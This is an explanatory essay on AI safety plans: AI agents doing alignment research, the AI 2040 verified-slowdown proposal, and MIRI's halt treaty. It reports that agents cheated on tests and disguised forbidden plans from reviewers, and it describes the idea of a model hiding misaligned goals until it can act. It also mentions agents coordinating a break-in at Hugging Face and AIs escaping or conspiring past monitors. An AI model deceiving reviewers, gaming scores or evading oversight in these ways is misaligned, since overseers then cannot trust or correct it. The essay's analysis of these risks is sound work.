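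For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours' work. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

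The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full process, scores 72%. This is the best evidence so far that one generation of models can help align the next, though it is limited because Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through heavy training on other tasks.

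The agents cheated less this time, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model confirmed the cheating, so the true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

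In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success. Anthropic has tested whether AI could take over some of those judgements. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

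### Failures that nobody sees

Both experiments worked because the agents got a score within hours. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most dangerous failures give no such feedback. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, he says an intelligent agent with the wrong goals might understand that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers would then discover the problem too late to fix it.

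Chen and colleagues accept part of this. Their agents can't work on a fault that no test measures, and some faults may be too rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test for them. The researchers propose training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. This could help with faults that grow gradually, but it would help less with a behaviour that first appears when a model becomes able to hide it, because earlier generations would provide no examples.

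### Checking the work

Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. Some research tasks have clear answers, such as checking whether a proof is valid. But alignment also requires judgements on which experts disagree and are often wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. Agents that learn from human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

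Physicists made errors of judgement too. In the nineteenth century most of them believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and it took new experiments and Einstein's theory to change their minds. That delay did no lasting harm, but a company that wrongly judges a superhuman model to be safe may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

Combining the evidence from many studies is another source of error. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. These numbers are illustrative. Using AI systems as researchers would make the problem worse, because thousands of copies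 of one model share training and blind spots.

One reply is that checking an idea is usually easier than discovering it. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. They expect checking to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to explain their work clearly. In the later experiment, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

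Researchers also hope to split hard judgements into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person has to settle only one small point. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the small points will be just as hard to judge, and that no existing method handles shared errors well. They recommend testing methods on questions that only experts can answer, to see whether a method helps non-experts reach the right answer. It seems sensible to require such tests before any company hands over a safety assessment to AI systems.

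A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu objects more bluntly that the plan is circular. OpenAI admits that it is losing its ability to read its models' reasoning, and it wants to solve this by building an AI researcher whose reasoning it may not be able to read. The objection is fair if the first AI researcher is already too capable to check. It is weaker if developers start with a less capable system that they can check and move up in small steps, so the size of each step matters a lot.

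### Less oversight by design

Even work that people could check in principle may go unchecked if there is too much of it. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, an article for the magazine *The Argument*, the journalist Piper (2026) observes that companies intend to automate AI development, which necessarily means less human oversight, although one might expect them to watch their models more closely after the break-in at Hugging Face. She imagines a head of research reading an AI-written report on the next generation of models, with another report arriving before the first is finished. In this scenario, two years of work gets done in two weeks according to the summary, but nobody is sure they can trust the AI that wrote it. Piper believes that the public would try to stop this if people understood it, and she wants governments to regulate the companies.

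OpenAI responds that people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents also still need help from researchers, who had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

That describes the present. Piper is writing about where the companies are heading, and their own documents largely support her. In August, OpenAI's research staff were getting about three days of agents' work for every day they worked themselves. If they did nothing else, they could spend more than two and a half hours reviewing each day of agents' work. If the ratio were a hundred to one, they would have less than five minutes. Anthropic already reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. AI reviewers can take on more of the reading, as they did in Chen and colleagues'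 experiment, but people then have to trust those reviewers.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Being Against Handoverism*, Leike denies Dean Ball's claim that the industry has a "silent consensus" to hand over control altogether. Mowshowitz also reports that Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Barak thinks this will fail at the current pace and would need a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to design. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies dislike handing over control but have no better plan, short of not building superintelligence.

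### How long it would take

Kokotajlo disagrees with the developers mostly about time. He expects researchers to have to stop more than once on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps repeat training with a different design. Some safety measures will also slow training. He thinks finishing in three months is absurd and that a year would probably be too short.

Chen and colleagues give a related reason for doubt. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Capability research gets feedback sooner than safety research, so the same AI workforce could speed it up more.

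A company can make up the difference by waiting, as OpenAI has promised to do if necessary. For the pause to benefit safety, though, the company has to decide how to use the computing power it frees. This August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models for security reasons, and the computing power for one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

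Kokotajlo relies on automated alignment research in his own proposal, which includes a long pause once AI reaches the level of the best human experts. He doubts that people working without AI could solve alignment even in ten years. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people could do it in a few years, provided that they are honest and really are trying to help. He doesn't expect them to have that much time on the present course.

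## The AI 2040 proposal for a verified slowdown

The long pause that Kokotajlo wants is part of Plan A, the most detailed public plan for reaching superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors set it out in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and to inspect each other's data centres. Companies build AI as good as the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then hold it at that level for several years. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it would have without the deal.

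### A recommendation written as a story

The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, which the group thinks governments will probably not follow, but it also predicts what would happen if they did.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the proposal's assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The American government makes only good choices, while every other government does what the authors think it really would, including cheating when it would benefit.

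"AI 2040" is written as a story because its authors believe most AI policies fail a test they call scenario scrutiny. In this test, someone who favours a policy writes a detailed, plausible account of it succeeding, which makes the policy's gaps hard to ignore. A writer who tried this with OpenAI's capability limits would have to decide which company reached the first limit, who checked its figures, and what its rivals did when it asked for an exception. Armed forces similarly rehearse a war over Taiwan, although no real war would follow the script.

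The story format made it hard for Richard Ngo, who advised on drafts, to tell which events the authors hope for and which they included for realism, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo would have removed the dates because he thinks many people will remember only that the plan ends with superintelligence in 2040. Kokotajlo agrees that nobody in 2037 should stick to a timetable from 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that the pause should last longer if alignment goes badly or society is struggling to cope, and could be shorter if the agreement looks about to collapse.

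### What the two governments would agree

The story begins with AI as the main issue in the 2028 American election. The next president offers China a deal based on four principles.

Kokotajlo thinks the most important measure is to gain time by banning rapid self-improvement. Companies could still build better models, but at roughly the pace of the past two decades. Both governments would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together.

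Companies would also have to publish their research. Anyone could read the logs of their training data centres and see the models' designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations and model weights would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to speed up safety research and to make it harder for an executive or official to give AI systems hidden loyalties.

If research were public and nobody were allowed to race ahead, dozens of companies in many countries could catch up. AI 2040 favors this because a few people who controlled the only advanced AI could dominate everyone else. The last principle is that progress should be reversible, so if the deal collapsed, the computing power built under it would be destroyed.

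Companies in the story reach what AI 2040 calls "top-expert-dominating AI" in the mid-2030s, meaning a system about as good as a leading human expert in practically every profession. The companies then stop making models more capable but keep making copies, many of which work on alignment. Because the copies may be misaligned themselves, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out of a data centre would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices.

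By 2040 the governments trust AI enough to give it the final say over a few critical matters. An aligned system could, for example, refuse a president's order to launch nuclear weapons during a coup, while elected leaders would still decide everyday policy. Alexander thinks there would then be much less hurry, and that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should wait.

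Alexander gives three main reasons for not going more slowly before then. First, agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, a secret project could eventually catch up, which AI 2040 estimates would take somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so one day a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspecting large data centres would no longer prevent that.

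### How each side would check on the other

The whole plan depends on inspecting computing hardware. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes this as one of the most promising ways to check what developers are doing, because advanced AI needs so much hardware. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing what their owners had declared, and that no unknown ones existed.

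Finding the chips is probably the easier job. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and sales records would help to trace others. According to Alexander, the authors think the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed sites where each could send auditors.

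Chip smuggling makes a slowdown harder to verify. Kokotajlo points out that if smugglers have brought chips into China without the government's knowledge, China can't prove that it has declared all the chips it has, even if it wants to. The United States might reasonably suspect a secret project. He therefore favors either enforcing America's export controls properly or repealing them.

Inside a licensed data centre, each side would need evidence about the other's work without learning all of its secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to get it:

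1. Devices attached to the network cables record what passes between the machines.
2. The operator commits to those records in advance, so that it can't change them later without being caught.
3. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection repeat that work and compare the results.

Random checks reduce the work of inspection. If inspectors repeated the calculations behind a random 1% of the records, a company that had falsified ten records would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. With 300 false records, its chance would fall to about 5%. Secretly training a large model would probably require far more false records than that. These estimates are valid only if the devices recorded everything and repeating a calculation would reveal a false record.

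The 80,000 Hours summary estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap, but the hardware still has to be developed, which Alexander estimates would take one or two years. A president who wanted a deal in 2029 would therefore need the work to begin by about 2027. Kokotajlo urges engineers and companies to start now.

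The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project, but their share of the world's computing power would shrink as the legal data centres grew. In the scenario, total computing power rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.015%. This growth makes cheating less useful, but it also creates the plan's most serious weakness.

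### Destroying the hardware if the deal collapses

If the agreement ended in 2033 and the race resumed, companies would have far more computing power than in 2030. They could then reach superintelligence much faster than if nobody had signed. To address this, AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can disable the data centres that the other has built since the deal.

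AI 2040 proposes two ways for the United States and China to be able to shut down each other's AI chips, and recommends using both. New American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Staff would presumably destroy the chips before the rival's forces arrived, but losing a data centre this way would be less likely to start a war than a missile strike on Virginia. If Canada refused to host the data centres, Kokotajlo expects that another country would accept in return for money and influence.

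In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, had already supported a looser form of deterrence, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or perhaps by bombing its data centres. They argued that the great powers were already in this position because AI projects are easy to attack.

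Sabotage of this kind doesn't need a treaty, so it could restrain a race even if negotiations failed. But each government would have to rely largely on its spies to judge what the other was doing, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The AI 2040 version gives both sides better information and a less violent way to respond, but requires them to make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

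Tom Davidson doubts that this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new data centres to wooden towers that a city builds while holding back a fire. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power grows by a factor of 10ⁿ, the explosion therefore speeds up by a factor of 5ⁿ. By Davidson's reading of the scenario, this gives:

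| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion compared with 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

Real research would probably take longer than 14 hours because of other delays, but the table shows why destruction has to be quick. If inspectors took several days to agree that someone was cheating, the cheater might already have superintelligence or have copied its best model to a safe place.

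Davidson's greatest concern is that neither government would go through with destroying the other's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because the other would hit back. Here, too, each country would know that if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would lose its own, but Plan A requires them to attack anyway. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because a country that kept those could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, this could mean wrecking most of the physical economy.

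The threat would be least credible coming from China. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. Each country keeps a reserve of computing power from before the deal that its rival can't destroy, and the American reserve is ten times the size of the Chinese one. If China punished an American violation, its computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

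Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. This would remove the hesitation, much as the circuit breaker did on the futures exchange in 2010. But trading there resumed five seconds later, whereas destroyed chips can't be restored. It would be safer to automate only the withholding of the coded messages, because a government could start sending them again the next day if the alarm proved false.

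He also suggests stopping chip production during the slowdown and letting capabilities rise through careful improvements in software. An intelligence explosion would then have fewer chips to run on. Governments could also change their minds later, since it is easier to start building data centres than to demolish them. But a secret project would keep its full 1.5% share of the world's chips, and better software is easier to steal than hardware. More hardware also lets companies run large models that reason in readable text, while software gains might come from models that think in a form nobody can read. Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure, and he remains sympathetic to the plan as a whole.

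### The four alternatives

The authors wrote shorter stories about four other choices the president could make:

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained | Main weakness, in the authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China | About ten years | The deal might collapse |
| B | Slows down somewhat and sabotages Chinese AI | As long as it can hold China back | The conflict might escalate |
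| C | Uses its lead over China to be more careful | A few months | Safety work needs longer |
| D | Races | None | People lose control, or very few keep it |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down the development of new models | As long as the ban lasts | It is hard to win support for a ban and to keep it in force |

The choice between Plan A and Plan C depends mostly on how long alignment will take. If a few extra months would be enough, the United States could give up part of its lead to slow down, without needing China's agreement. The waiting periods that Amodei proposes for American companies would be something like Plan C. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take years, which is longer than any American lead.

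Americans tend to ask whether China would accept inspectors, but Plan A also requires the United States to accept Chinese ones. In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check that American companies are obeying the rules.

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S disagree about how long an agreement can last and what people should do in the meantime. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a shutdown, calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks the attempt might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

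### Life during the slowdown

Few people would experience Plan A as slow. An expert-level AI can do a person's job for less money, and the number of these AI workers could double once or twice a year as factories made more chips and robots. In the scenario, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Governments then limit growth to roughly one doubling a year by selling tradable permits for computing power and robots.

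In AI 2040, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Robots build new apartments, and medicine advances quickly. New political parties and ideologies replace the old ones. Kokotajlo expects people to enjoy the wealth but find the change "bewildering and scary".

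These are the most speculative figures in the plan. In *Superintelligence soon*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one. Mowshowitz also thinks the growth forecasts are optimistic, but says the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. This is mostly true of inspections and the ban on rapid self-improvement. The dividend depends more on fast growth, because people could lose their jobs before the economy was rich enough to support them.

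AI 2040 doesn't claim that its plan is safe. Its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo estimates roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he considers the other options worse.

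### Too many unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception by AI systems, at first thought Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He later decided that this was because the problem is hard, and that the plan is the best answer so far. Both reactions are reasonable. If success took six independent steps, each with a 70% chance, the plan would have about a 12% chance of working, which is within the authors' own range.

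The steps aren't really independent, though, because a single frightening accident could make Washington, Beijing and the companies all more willing to act. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut AI down. But they usually agreed too late, after a superintelligence had escaped. Kokotajlo also points out that an American alliance with the Soviet Union was unthinkable until Germany invaded it in 1941.

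China may not want a deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably believe that time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He expects them to reconsider if they see more accidents or conclude that they can't catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, gives reasons to doubt that they will conclude this. It puts America's lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in robots, batteries, electricity and many other technologies. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. The best time to negotiate may therefore be while neither side is confident of winning, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about sharing power also suggests.

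Agreeing on terms would still be difficult. Plan A lets China catch up in algorithms but preserves an American advantage in computing power. Mowshowitz reports that some critics think China would never accept permanent second place and that America would insist on first. He thinks a bargain would be hard to find but not impossible, because both countries would gain so much from it.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that a president might nationalise AI companies if voters feared them, a possibility the story leaves out. The reader doubted that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate with China would leave it in private hands. Nationalisation would make the plan's hope of many competing companies much harder to achieve.

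### Who settles a dispute?

The plan describes in detail how governments would find out what companies are doing, but only briefly how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company in 2031 develops a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think this is too dangerous, because a model could gain new abilities after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators disagree. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America accepts one too.

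*Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the proposal's authors want "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling every disagreement by force, and few would agree to let a rival cripple their economy without knowing what steps would come first. Experts might also argue for weeks about whether a new training method was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch within minutes.

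The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even without a better design, inspections and a shared threat would improve on the present. That may be true once the system exists, but it doesn't make the deal easier to sign. Governments could ban a disputed method while a technical panel takes up to 30 days to examine it. They could also agree on smaller penalties, such as switching off one data centre for a week.

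### Openness, secrecy and privacy

Publishing research makes it easier to find dangerous practices, but it also helps anyone running a secret project. A hidden laboratory with few chips would get the world's best algorithms without paying for the research, and it could use methods that everyone else had agreed to ban. Only part of the progress would be reversible if the deal collapsed, because chips can be destroyed but published algorithms can't be withdrawn.

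Plan A relies mainly on the secret project having too little hardware. In a LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asked what would happen if the project discovered a far more efficient, brain-like design. The reply was that breakthroughs that need so little computing power have been rare, and that Plan A shouldn't make them much more common. This is reasonable for a few years, but less so for a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems are doing research.

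The plan also raises a privacy problem, because inspectors could tap the cables of data centres that carried the world's medical questions, business plans and political arguments. According to the critical essay, the plan would let at most 100,000 top-end chips or their equivalent serve customers without recording their conversations, compared with up to 100 billion that could keep records. If both limits were reached, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The futurist Ramez Naam calls such proposals a recipe for authoritarianism, though he accepts that the authors mean well.

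The author who replied to the essay said the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D. Negotiators should take him at his word and write much higher limits for private use into the first draft. Inspectors need to know whether a data centre is training a dangerous model, but most of their work shouldn't require storing users' conversations.

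### Could AI stay at expert level?

A pause at expert level assumes that people can recognise that level. AI's abilities are uneven, so by the time it matched the best lawyers and surgeons, it might be far better than any person at programming or hacking. The limit would therefore have to cover the most dangerous skills separately. The plan partly does this, since the models released to the public are meant to be bad at AI research.

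The number of AIs is a bigger difficulty. None of Kokotajlo's billion fast-thinking researchers would be a superintelligence alone, but together they would probably outperform the tens of thousands of human experts in the DeepMind definition. If so, the pause would limit how intelligent each system was while the group became superintelligent. Watching each AI separately might not reveal a plan spread across thousands of them, as OpenAI's agents showed on a small scale when they coordinated their break-in at Hugging Face.

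"AI 2040" proposes having AI systems from rival companies watch each other and hiring teams that constantly try to defeat the safeguards. This would make a conspiracy among the AIs harder, but governments should still limit how many copies may work together on AI research. Companies would also feel growing pressure to end the pause. As more of them gained enough hardware to start an intelligence explosion, each would have more rivals to fear, since any one of them could start it.

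### If progress stalls

A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished AI 2040 had covered in more depth a world in which self-improvement slows down or stops. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, says people who don't should oppose anything like Plan A, because it has real downsides.

If AI never reached expert level, a ceiling at that level would restrict nobody, and the inspection equipment would be a modest waste. But a country that had moved its data centres abroad and given a rival the power to switch them off would have taken a serious military and economic risk for nothing. It would make sense to install the monitoring first and to delay putting data centres under rivals' control until AI was measurably speeding up its own development.

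Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that believers and sceptics agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept, since believers expect such events and sceptics don't. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such a promise and who would keep it, since developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little fuss. Unemployment would also be a late signal, because AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs.

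### Starting at home

Within weeks of publishing the plan, Kokotajlo said he would change the order of its steps. Ngo had argued that AI 2040 was too quick to assume a race with China, when many Americans already want strict rules whatever China does. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it.

He mainly suggests limiting how companies use their computing power. He thinks they now use perhaps half of it for research and training. A law could require them to use 80% for serving customers and only 20% for research. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, and customers might pay less because more capacity would be available to them.

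The usual objection is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American ideas, through published work, leaks, probable spying and training on the outputs of American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This would probably hold for a while, but the effect would weaken as the gap closed and Chinese companies had less left to copy. China would also have less reason to accept limits of its own if an American slowdown had already let it catch up.

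Even so, a domestic law would help prepare for a treaty. American regulators would learn how to inspect data centres and would test the equipment before two hostile governments had to rely on it. Kokotajlo also wants the law to divide the power it creates. A president could stop a company from starting an intelligence explosion, but the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress would oversee the decision.

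## The case for halting development

Kokotajlo recommends Plan A even though he gives it roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. Supporters of a halt think nobody should accept that risk while people can still choose not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a worldwide ban, and MIRI has drafted a treaty to establish one.

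### Why the first failure would be the last

Their argument starts with how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can look for the line that causes a fault. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can tell what most of those numbers mean. Developers therefore can't write an aim into a model, and can only reward good behaviour and hope that it comes from the aims they wanted.

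Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might pursue something that only coincided with helpfulness during training. The difference might not show until the model was powerful enough to have new options. Even without hating anyone, it would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people "tend to die as a side effect", as Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking.

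The last step in the argument is that developers would get only one attempt at controlling a system that could overpower humanity. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the cause, as AI companies do whenever a chatbot misbehaves. With a system this powerful, developers would have to succeed the first time, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

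Some readers reject any talk of AI having aims. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. The argument can still hold if AI has no real wants. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they wanted anything, and a much more capable system that behaved as if it had a harmful goal would be just as dangerous as one that really had it.

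The bigger dispute is about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Amodei thinks the failures of current models teach researchers a lot, and Claude Sonnet's success in aligning an early version of a stronger model is some evidence for this. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replies that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that alignment is unsolved, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain.

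Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 800 million deaths. That would justify very expensive precautions, but whether it justifies a halt depends on the losses a halt would cause and whether it would be maintained.

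### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute still wants people to build useful AI tools, according to its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

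People who agree on little else have signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist. Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson also signed, according to the conservative group Turning Point USA, which counted more than 29,000 signatures soon after the launch. The total has since reached 71,390.

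*New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Such a short statement can attract wide support partly because it leaves open how close to superintelligence a company may go, who would enforce the ban, and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

### MIRI's draft treaty

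Scher and colleagues fill in many of those details in a draft agreement of fifteen articles. They propose that the United States and China lead it, because they estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The two countries would sit on an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

The main limit applies to the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that a computer performs while training a model.

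| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows. The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

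Each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a banned training run. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, subject to inspection methods much like those in Plan A.

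The draft also **restricts research**, because better methods can make AI more capable without more chips. Countries would ban the design of better AI chips and any work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them.

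If a government or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, even in a country outside the treaty, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. A country could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

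Plan A would let companies reach the level of top human experts before pausing. MIRI would stop them before AI could automate AI research, a point that may already be passing. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could advance AI research much. They warned that once it could, a halt would need to control the use of those models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive. Since then, the share of Anthropic's research done by AI systems has risen steeply, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict some existing models.

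### Asking a court to stop the companies

In November 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

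The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five of the companies' practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable ones. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their own computers, and quote the companies' executives warning about the technology.

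When Bot Mutiny published its report on 13 November, no court had ruled on the lawsuit and no company had filed a response. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so Chinese developers could carry on. The judge would also have to define a "more capable" model and find some way to check compliance. The lawsuit could still be useful if it got far enough for the court to make the companies hand over internal evidence about the risks.

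### Could anyone enforce a halt?

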